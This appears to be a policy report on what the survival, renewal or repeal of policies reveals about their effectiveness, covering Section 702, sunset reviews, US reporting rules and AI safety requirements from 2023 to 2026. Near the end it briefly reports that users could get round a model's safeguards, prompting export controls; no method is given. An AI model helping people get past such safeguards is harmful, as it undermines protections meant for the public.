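Congress used these renewals to amend the law. By 2024 critics had drawn attention to FBI searches that broke the rules on Americans' data, and Congress responded by requiring annual training and closer supervision of sensitive searches. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in all. These changes show that legislators examined how the FBI used the programme, but they are weaker evidence that the surveillance prevented attacks. CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

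Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, and new evidence about its results seems to have played little part. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that privacy concerns defeated a five-year renewal and an 18-month one in the House in April. Short extensions followed. According to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*, Congress was close to a three-year renewal until Trump announced he would put Bill Pulte, a political ally, in charge of the intelligence agencies. Democrats feared Pulte would misuse the data, and the House rejected an extension of even a few weeks. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Trump later made his support for renewal depend on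 an elections bill.

The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, in this case in March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

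### What else decides a renewal

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on the law that would apply if the temporary one expired, and on whether a few key politicians could accept that law. In the United States, these politicians include the president, the middle member of the House majority and the 60th senator, whose vote can overcome a filibuster.

Suppose the lead-paint act requires a test every five years, and that if it expired, an older law requiring a test every year would come back into force. Legislators who think all testing is useless would vote to renew the act, because yearly tests would be worse. If expiry would instead end all testing, the same legislators would let the act expire, even though it had the same results in both cases.

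Renewal deadlines also give organised interests an opportunity to lobby. The large landlord that had already stripped its paint gained 1 million dollars a year from the lead-paint act. If the act comes up for renewal every five years, the landlord has 5 million dollars at stake each time. Gersen points out that a temporary law should be worth less to an interest group than a permanent one, but legislators can ask for support again at every renewal. A series of short deals may therefore bring them more than a single long one.

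The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that favours smaller government, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to expand government because legislators feel obliged to pass those bills. Temporary laws can also build up support. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes a subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was very hard to repeal.

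These arguments are about incentives and don't show how many renewals lobbying has decided. To find out, researchers could compare lobbying in renewal years with lobbying in other years, and check whether a policy's measured results still predict its renewal after accounting for lobbying.

A renewal shows even less about whether a policy works when legislators attach it to a must-pass bill. Banner and Backbone reports that Senator Mark Warner sees this as the only way to renew Section 702 in 2026. If Congress put the renewal in the annual defence bill, members would not vote on it separately, and those who opposed the surveillance might vote for the bill to fund the armed forces.

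### What to look for in a decision to keep a policy

Five features help to show whether a government kept a policy because of its results, whether or not a sunset clause forced the decision:

1. The new government reviewed the policy. A cabinet paper or a hearing can show that people with the power to end it considered doing so.
2. It had data on outcomes. For the lead-paint act, this means an estimate of the poisonings it prevented, not the number of inspections. Officials often lacked such data even when they were grading federal programmes under George W. Bush.
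3. It could have removed the policy cheaply. If removal would have caused years of litigation, the government might have kept the policy whatever the data showed.
4. Its reasons referred to results. Reasons that officials recorded before the decision are better evidence than a public statement afterwards.
5. It changed the parts that performed badly. A minister who keeps the lead tests but drops an information leaflet that had no effect has probably read the evaluation.

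The features are most convincing together. For example, if a government could repeal the policy with a signature but has no data on its results, it can't be keeping the policy because of those results.

### Tracing one decision

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single decision. The researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence should exist if each were true, and looks for it in memos, drafts, minutes, dates and interviews. Evidence supports an explanation only if it would be less likely under the rival explanations.

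Political scientists distinguish a hoop test, which a correct explanation should almost always pass, from a smoking-gun test, which a wrong explanation would rarely pass. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a minister kept the lead-paint act because of its results. Checking whether the ministry had data on poisonings would be a hoop test, with a 95 per cent chance that it did if the results were the minister's reason and a 50 per cent chance if they were not. Looking for a memo in which the minister cites those data as the reason would be a smoking-gun test, with a 30 per cent chance of finding one if the results were the reason and a 3 per cent chance if they were not.

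| Evidence | Probability that results decided it, if the researcher finds the evidence | Probability if the evidence did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Data on poisonings (hoop test) | 66% | 9% |
| Memo citing the data (smoking-gun test) | 91% | 42% |

If a ministry had no data on a policy's results, that almost rules out the explanation that the government kept the policy because it saw evidence that it worked. The lack of a memo citing such evidence only weakens that explanation, because ministers often don't record their reasons.

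The Sunset Advisory Commission's review of the Texas Lottery Commission found that the agency "often played a passive role in critical functions" and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the Legislature passed neither of the two sunset bills for the agency, so it ceased to exist on 1 September. A separate act moved the lottery to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation.

Legislators may have abolished the agency because of the review's findings. This explanation passes a hoop test, since the reviewers documented the agency's faults before the Legislature acted. The act also contains many of the review's recommendations, which would be surprising if legislators had ignored the review.

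But legislators may have been reacting to a scandal. In 2023 one group had won a $95 million jackpot by buying almost every combination of numbers, and state investigations began in early 2025, while the Legislature was in session. Under that pressure, legislators might have abolished the agency whatever the review had found. Their decision to move the lottery to the licensing department also fits poorly with the idea that they were learning carefully from reviews. In 2020–21 the Sunset Advisory Commission had found that the department was stretched after decades of taking on new or troubled programmes, although the Legislature did cut 29 licences from its workload after that review.

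The review probably shaped the details of the new act, but the scandal explains the agency's abolition at least as well as the review does. Drafts and letters from 2024 would help show which led to the abolition. If legislators were planning to abolish the agency before the investigations began, the review would be the more likely cause.

The decision to keep the lottery is weak evidence that it does more good than harm. The findings concerned how the agency managed the lottery, not its effects on gamblers or public services, and ending it would have cost the state the money from ticket sales. Under the new act, the lottery will have another limited review and will end on 1 September 2029 unless the Legislature renews it.

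### Re-adoption after repeal

Governments sometimes bring back a policy that had ended, as Ontario did with its school curriculum. Inertia can't explain such a return, but the government may have had reasons other than the policy's earlier results.

Section 702 replaced a law that had lapsed. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that made it easier to collect foreigners' communications. It expired in February 2008, and in July Congress enacted Section 702, which gave the government similar powers under more detailed rules. The first law might have produced useful intelligence, but Congress had reasons to replace it that didn't depend on its results. The same president and the same Congress still faced the same pressure from the intelligence agencies. Approvals under the first law could last up to a year, so the earliest could have started to run out in August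 2008.

A new event can also make re-adoption likely whether or not the policy worked. Suppose a government has repealed the lead-paint act, and a later one has a 40 per cent chance of restoring it if it worked and a 20 per cent chance if it didn't. An observer who gave the act a 50 per cent chance of having worked should raise that to 67 per cent on seeing it restored. But if a child dies of lead poisoning in a rented flat, and public anger raises the chances of restoration to 90 and 85 per cent, seeing the act restored should raise the observer's estimate only to 51 per cent.

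Researchers can check for such pressure by looking at places without the policy. If neighbouring countries adopt lead tests for the first time in the same year, a shared cause is a more likely explanation for the renewal than the old act's results.

A policy's return is better evidence that it works if the party that repealed it also restores it, especially if poisonings had risen in the meantime and the party's ministers gave that as their reason. Republican presidents have brought back the Mexico City policy three times, but their party had supported it all along.

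## What the survival of older reporting rules has shown

A reporting rule, such as one for compute, requires companies to disclose an activity but lets them continue it. If the lead-paint act had only required landlords to publish their test results, a landlord with lead in every flat could have complied without stripping any paint. The act would have protected children only if tenants, doctors or journalists had read the results and put pressure on landlords.

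Reporting is usually cheap, so a successor gains little by ending it. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that cutting 3 per cent of the hours companies spent on the Toxics Release Inventory, a large reporting programme, would save about 6 million dollars a year. That implies a total cost of about 200 million a year, or 4 billion over 20 years. By comparison, EPA (2026) estimates that repealing most of its 2024 emission limits for power plants would save up to 310 billion. In the model of the successor's decision, *v* is close to zero for a cheap rule, so a government may keep the rule even if it has never changed anyone's behaviour.

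A successor can also empty a reporting rule while leaving most of its text in place. It can raise the threshold above which companies must report, postpone the deadline, or announce that nobody will be fined for failing to file. Asking whether such a rule survived is therefore only the first of four useful questions:

1. Was the duty kept, and for how many of the companies it originally covered?
2. Were the reports accurate?
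3. Did anyone use them?
4. Did the companies change their behaviour because they had to report?

Three American rules on toxic chemicals, greenhouse gases and company ownership have very different answers.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people. It then emerged that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they released into the air, water and soil, and the EPA publishes the figures.

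The inventory grew under Clinton, when the EPA added chemicals and industries and lowered some reporting thresholds. It shrank under George W. Bush. From 1995, a factory could file a short form, without quantities, for most chemicals if it released or otherwise handled no more than 500 pounds of each as waste. In December 2006, EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* raised that limit to 5,000 pounds, of which the factory could release up to 2,000.

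The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that the change could eliminate more than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 detailed reports. The EPA had defended the rule by pointing out that those reports covered less than 1 per cent of the total pounds released. Both figures can be right, because small releases add little to the national total. But a town whose only factory released 1,500 pounds a year could lose all the detail it had about those releases.

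The EPA had loosened the rule to reduce paperwork, not because the inventory was failing. GAO found that the White House budget office had pressed for the reduction, and that the EPA's managers had hurried to deliver it by the end of 2006. The agency's working group had earlier dropped the main option because of its effect on the inventory, so it had never analysed the option's costs and benefits. More than 100,000 people commented on the EPA's plans, but only about 30 comments were in favour.

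Congress reversed the rule in a March 2009 spending act, two months after Barack Obama took office, and EPA restored the 500-pound limit in April. The looser limits had applied to releases in 2006 and 2007. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* links the reversal to Senator Frank Lautenberg, one of the three senators who requested GAO's report.

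This is fairly good evidence that Congress restored the full reports because people used them. GAO had documented that use and suggested that Congress consider legislation. Nearly all the EPA's programme offices relied on the inventory, states used it to set fees and plan for emergencies, and the tax authorities used it to find companies that owed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. But Lautenberg had long favoured strict chemical regulation, and members voted on the reversal as part of a large spending act. GAO's evidence was also about the value of the information, and did not show that publishing it had reduced pollution.

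The inventory is still growing under the second Trump administration. In February 2026 the EPA added another PFAS, one of a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, bringing the number of PFAS listed to 206. EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* quotes an EPA official who called transparency "a critical step toward protecting public health". But a 2020 defence act requires the EPA to add new PFAS automatically each year, so the addition is weak evidence of what the administration would have chosen.

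### Whether disclosure cut toxic releases

Reported releases had fallen by 46 per cent by 1999, according to Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure* (2003). The EPA called the inventory "one of the most effective environmental programs ever legislated by Congress". But factories could have released less for other reasons, or released as much as before and reported less of it.

Reporting thresholds can make the reported fall in chemical releases larger than the real one. Suppose factories must report a chemical only if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. One factory uses 10,100 pounds and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 1,960 and doesn't have to report. Its reported releases fall by 2,000 pounds, but its real releases fall by only 40. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the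 reported decline in Massachusetts.

Some factories may also have reported wrong figures. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. It also tested the reports against Benford's law, which holds that in many natural sets of numbers the first digit is 1 about 30 per cent of the time and 9 less than 5 per cent of the time. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that factories were not estimating those emissions accurately.

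Some evidence also suggests that much of the decline was real. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, cite a 1998 audit by Natan and Miller of factories whose reported releases had changed a lot in the early years. Changes in operations and production explained more than 90 per cent of the reductions. *Toxic Releases and Risk Disparity* instead attributes many of the reductions in the early 1990s to changes in paperwork. The audit and Bennear's estimate can both be right, because an audit of large changes could miss many small factories that dropped below a reporting threshold.

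Currie and Schmieder's results suggest that the reports contained real information. The two researchers matched reported air releases to birth records and found that when releases in a county rose, babies were born earlier and lighter. The effect was larger for chemicals known to harm development than for other toxic chemicals, and larger for leaks near the ground, which stay close to the factory, than for smoke from tall chimneys. Invented figures would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Lower releases of three chemicals could account for about 3.9 per cent of the fall in infant mortality over the period, so disclosure would have been valuable even if it caused only a small part of the reduction in releases.

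Nobody can measure that contribution directly, because no one tracked toxic releases nationally before reporting began in 1987. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, looked for indirect evidence in oil refineries. The refineries had become much cleaner, mainly as a by-product of older rules limiting other air pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide. Toxic releases fell as refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants, and were lower where the older rules were stricter. Bui concluded that disclosure may have helped, most probably because state and local governments used the figures to regulate refineries more strictly.

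Bui also questioned earlier studies that found the share prices of dirty companies fell when the EPA published the figures. The EPA released all the companies' figures on the same day, so other news that day could have moved many of their share prices together. The earlier studies had treated each company as separate evidence, which made their results look more certain than they were. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices.

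Later research found that use of the data could have mixed effects. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that in states that selected and distributed the figures for local factories, releases fell in pounds but the risk to health hardly changed. That can happen if a factory stops releasing large amounts of a mildly toxic chemical but keeps releasing a few pounds of a very toxic one. Li (2019) found that regulators carried out significantly fewer activities under the Clean Air Act at factories that had to report to the inventory. Li's comparison is strong because it uses the size limits for reporting and a 1998 extension to new industries. If regulators did less because the factories were already disclosing, some of the benefit of disclosure may have been lost.

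Overall, toxic releases probably did fall, but by less than the reports suggest. Disclosure caused an unknown share of that fall.

### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

Since 2010, facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to the EPA, which publishes them. The programme began as a regulation under Obama and stayed in force throughout Trump's first term. Keeping it required no decision, so its survival through that term is weak evidence that anyone in the administration thought it worked.

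In September 2025 Trump's second administration proposed to end reporting for nearly all types of facility. Parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the programme but not have to report until 2034. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* says that the EPA has received more than 50,000 comments and has not yet finalised the proposal.

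Meanwhile, the EPA has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, first from March to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027. It made the second change without prior public comment, using the same "good cause" exception that the White House has recommended for repealing regulations. One reason it gave was that its electronic reporting system would not be ready in time. Two environmental groups sued on 22 October. The reporting requirement still legally applies to more than 8,000 facilities, but none has yet had to report its 2025 emissions.

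Trump's administration kept the programme in his first term and tried to end most of it in his second. The second administration's stronger opposition to limits on greenhouse gases explains this better than the programme's results, which are unlikely to have changed enough between the two terms. In September 2026 the administration repealed most of the 2024 standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest, and a government that doesn't intend to limit emissions has less reason to measure them.

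Many others use the measurements. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* counts at least nine state programmes that rely on or refer to the federal rules. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities could become obsolete if those rules disappear, while California has protected itself by citing versions of them from particular dates. Businesses also asked the EPA to keep all or part of the programme, partly because the figures help them comply with foreign laws and show customers that their products have low emissions. They had already paid to set up their reporting systems.

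Companies can support federal reporting without wanting it to be strict. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how the oil and gas industry tried to save the federal system while weakening its methane reporting. The reports also vary in accuracy. Large coal-fired power stations measure the carbon dioxide in their chimneys continuously, but oil and gas companies have had to estimate many of their methane leaks.

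Researchers could test this programme's effect on behaviour better than the Toxics Release Inventory's because another agency was already collecting emissions data. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) summarises a study that used difference-in-differences, as the study of Mexico's cash payments did, to compare power plants above and below the 25,000-ton threshold before and after 2010. According to the Niskanen Center, the Department of Energy had long gathered figures from both groups, though in a much less visible form.

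After reporting began, companies lowered emission rates at plants that had to report but raised them by 25 to 60 per cent at their plants below the reporting threshold. Some of the improvement therefore came from moving emissions to plants the programme didn't count.

The shift does not necessarily cancel the gain, because plants below the threshold are small. If a plant that emits 15,000 tons a year raised its emissions rate by 60 per cent and generated the same amount of electricity, it would emit an extra 9,000 tons. A coal plant that emits 4 million tons could offset that by lowering its rate by less than a quarter of 1 per cent. But a company that owns mostly small plants could still increase its total emissions while its published figures improved.

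### Company ownership and the Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act was meant to stop criminals from hiding money in anonymous companies. It requires companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, who owns or controls them. Congress passed it as part of a defence act that became law on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto, though Trump had objected to other parts of that act. Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* notes that Marco Rubio, now Trump's secretary of state, praised the ownership law when he was a senator.

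FinCEN wrote the detailed rule under Biden, and reporting began in January 2024. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) says the rule covered tens of millions of companies. Companies that already existed then had until 1 January 2025 to file, but conflicting court decisions left many unsure whether they had to.

The second Trump administration then ended most of the reporting duty without changing the statute. The Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not enforce penalties under the existing deadlines, according to National Law Review's *2026 Updates to Corporate Transparency Act* (2026). Later that month FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, using a power in the act to decide which companies must report. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only certain foreign companies registered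 to do business in the country must still report, and only about their foreign owners.

A federal appeals court upheld the act itself in December 2025, and opponents have asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. On 21 August 2026, a week after the final exemption took effect, the administration filed a brief defending the act as constitutional. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* reports that the administration also acknowledged in the brief that a future administration could withdraw the exemptions. Someone tracking only the statute would count the policy as having survived a hostile government, although almost every company it was written for no longer has to report.

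The government had little time to learn from the reports before it made this decision. It stopped enforcing the duty only two months after the main deadline, and many existing companies may never have filed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule burdensome for "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said that removing it would not harm national security. The second claim concerns the rule's value, but so soon after the deadline there can have been little evidence about whether the reports helped investigators or deterred criminals.

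It will also be harder to find out later, because FinCEN plans to delete the information that Americans have already submitted. Researchers and investigators will then be unable to check those reports against other records or see which cases they might have helped solve. A future government that restored the duty would have to collect everything again. Some of the same information will still exist elsewhere. Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons* notes that banks must still ask many of their corporate customers who owns them.

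### Which rules governments cut

| | Toxics Release Inventory | Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | Corporate Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the duty kept? | Yes, apart from looser limits for two years | On paper, but the EPA has postponed reports and proposed to end most of them | The statute was, but American companies are exempt |
| Were reports accurate? | Partly | Better for large coal plants than for methane | Hard to judge, because full reporting had barely begun |
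| Did anyone use them? | Yes, widely | Yes, including states and companies | Hard to judge, for the same reason |
| Did behaviour change? | Releases fell, but disclosure's share is unknown | Yes at power plants, with some emissions moved to plants that don't report | Hard to judge, for the same reason |

Only the inventory has had a decision in its favour that seems connected to results, and those results were about use of its data. Governments' decisions do not match the strength of the evidence that reporting changed what companies did. That evidence is clearest for the greenhouse gas programme, yet the EPA has proposed to end most of that programme. The evidence is much weaker for the inventory, which is still growing.

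The successor's attitude to the rule's purpose or cost predicts the cuts better. All three cuts came from Republican administrations that wanted to reduce the burden of regulation. In 2026 the EPA praised transparency about toxic chemicals while trying to end most greenhouse gas reporting, so it did not oppose disclosure in general. The difference fits the agency's views on climate policy better than it fits anything known about how well the two programmes work.

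Another common feature is that an agency could change who had to report without asking Congress. A statute does little to protect a reporting duty if it lets officials set the thresholds or grant exemptions. In 2006 the EPA loosened a statutory reporting duty, and Congress had to pass a law to restore it. The PFAS additions have been more secure because the law itself requires them.

Having many users seems to help a reporting rule survive, but it is not enough. Anyone can look up a local factory in the inventory, and opposition from people who used it this way helped persuade the EPA to drop a plan to collect reports only every other year. Tens of millions of companies had to file ownership reports, but these went into a secure database that the public could not search, so far more people felt the burden of the rule than could see any benefit. The greenhouse gas programme has users in state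 governments and in the industries that report to it, but their support has so far at most delayed its repeal.

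## AI safety requirements across changes of government, 2023 to 2026

The federal compute reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months. President Joe Biden ordered it in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other parts of Biden's AI policy continued under new names, and in June 2026 Trump's administration set up its own process for examining new models before release.

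### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators set thresholds for it because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

One way to estimate it starts from the model. A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text divided into short pieces, called tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. This gives a standard approximation:

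training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the main threshold in Biden's order. With 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers count only those parameters.

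One can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware. If 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

Whether a model exceeds the reporting threshold depends on what the developer counts. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Counting the pair as one would have halved every total. The rule also treated fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour, as training. But its threshold applied to a "training run", which left some doubt about whether developers had to add the stages together. A model could use 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its first stage and 5 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning,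 and exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ only if the two were added.

### The duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text, in Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report:

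- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy of the model), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous capabilities, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself.

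The order set temporary thresholds and allowed the commerce secretary to change them. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

Owners had to report the location and computing power of any computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The smallest such cluster could complete a reportable training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

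The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Commerce Department reasoned that makers of military equipment were already using AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building advanced models and whether the models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for enemies using them. Using an existing law let Biden impose the duty without new legislation. But the Act only permitted the government to demand the information. Only Biden's order instructed it to do so from AI developers, and that instruction would lapse if the order were revoked.

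### What the government collected

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau's proposed rule, published that September, confirms that it collected information this way. The Bureau did not publish the companies' names or answers, and the Defense Production Act generally forbids it to publish such information. The official record therefore does not show what the government learned from the survey.

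The survey probably produced more information about companies' plans and security than about finished models above the training threshold. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said that the training threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". By outside estimates, the first models above that threshold, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a month after the order ended.

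The proposed rule would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports. Each company would have had to tell the Bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the next six months. For example, it would have had to report a run planned for September by 15 April. It would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The Bureau put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if 15 reported.

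The Bureau never finalised the rule, before or after Biden left office. It took comments until 11 October 2024, and in mid-November the rule was still listed as a proposal in AGORA, a database of AI policies, under the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The regular reporting system therefore never began, and the survey is the only data collection that the official documents record.

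### The revocation

Federal compute reporting ended under the first rival administration, when Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump's order also ended dozens of Biden's other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, two months before the Bureau published its proposed rule. The repeal was easy because the new administration had no final rule to rescind and could leave the proposal unfinished.

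Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. The review gave officials a reason to look at each part separately, and they kept some parts.

### The testing institutes

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute had no power to regulate. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

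In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, but the centre kept the institute's central task of testing advanced models through voluntary agreements. It concentrates on risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks include assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader move from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security.

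The testing has expanded since the change of party. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit models before release.

The British institute went through a similar change. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept it after winning the election of July 2024, but within a month shelved 1.3 billion pounds of computing projects the Conservatives had announced. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI. The institute continued to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but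 the institute still depends on those companies' cooperation.

### Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI

The US government also uses AI itself, for instance to help decide who receives benefits. In March 2024 Biden's budget office set minimum safeguards for such uses in memorandum M-24-10. Trump's budget office replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which has a different title and tone but keeps many of the same requirements.

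| Provision | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Testing and an impact assessment before use | Required | Required |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| A way for people to appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Required where appropriate |
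| A separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination | Yes | No |
| Notice to people whom an AI-influenced decision has harmed | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| A chance to opt out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | Not required |
| Deadline for agencies | December 2024 | April 2026 |

Both memoranda told agencies to stop using AI that did not meet the requirements, and both let an agency's chief AI officer grant waivers. The second memorandum mainly dropped the protections against discrimination and some of the rights of people affected by decisions. It also gave agencies 16 more months to comply.

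Trump helped shape this policy before Biden did. In December 2020, near the end of his first term, he ordered agencies to list their uses of AI and signed the AI in Government Act, which requires the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and keep it up to date. His administration could rewrite the safeguards in 2025, but the law still required some guidance, whereas no law required compute reporting.

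### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which restored an official process for examining new models before release, but not compute reporting.

New models with unusual hacking abilities prompted the order. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. OpenAI had also announced its own cyber model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of debate between officials who worried about national security and others who feared that safety reviews would slow innovation.

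The administration revised the order several times before signing it. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the reviews mandatory. A May draft asked for access 90 days before release. According to Defense One (2026), the administration dropped it two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The final order asks for up to 30 days.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure,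 and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. But the provisions on advanced models differ a good deal.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
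| What brings a model under the order | Training compute | Performance on a classified cyber test |
| What the government gets | Information about training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | From the planning stage | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Dangers named | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events and self-copying | Cyberattacks |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | Not covered |

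Trump's order can give officials better evidence about a particular model, because they can test it themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. Biden's order covered more kinds of danger. It also gave officials earlier warning, because it required companies to report huge training runs they were still planning, which Trump's order doesn't.

The voluntary process may also miss important models. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worries that an administration could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies it dislikes. The leading developers welcomed the order. Anthropic called it an important step, and OpenAI asked the government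 to make testing of the most powerful models compulsory. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI's position reflects both real concern about safety and commercial interest, since large companies could meet such a requirement more easily than small ones.

### How the process has worked since June

Ten days after the signing, the government showed it could restrict a model without the new process. Anthropic had given officials a preview of its newest model and worked with them to reduce the risks (Mondaq, 2026) before releasing it to the public as Fable 5. After reports that users could get round Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department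 allowed a limited group of vetted users back on to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

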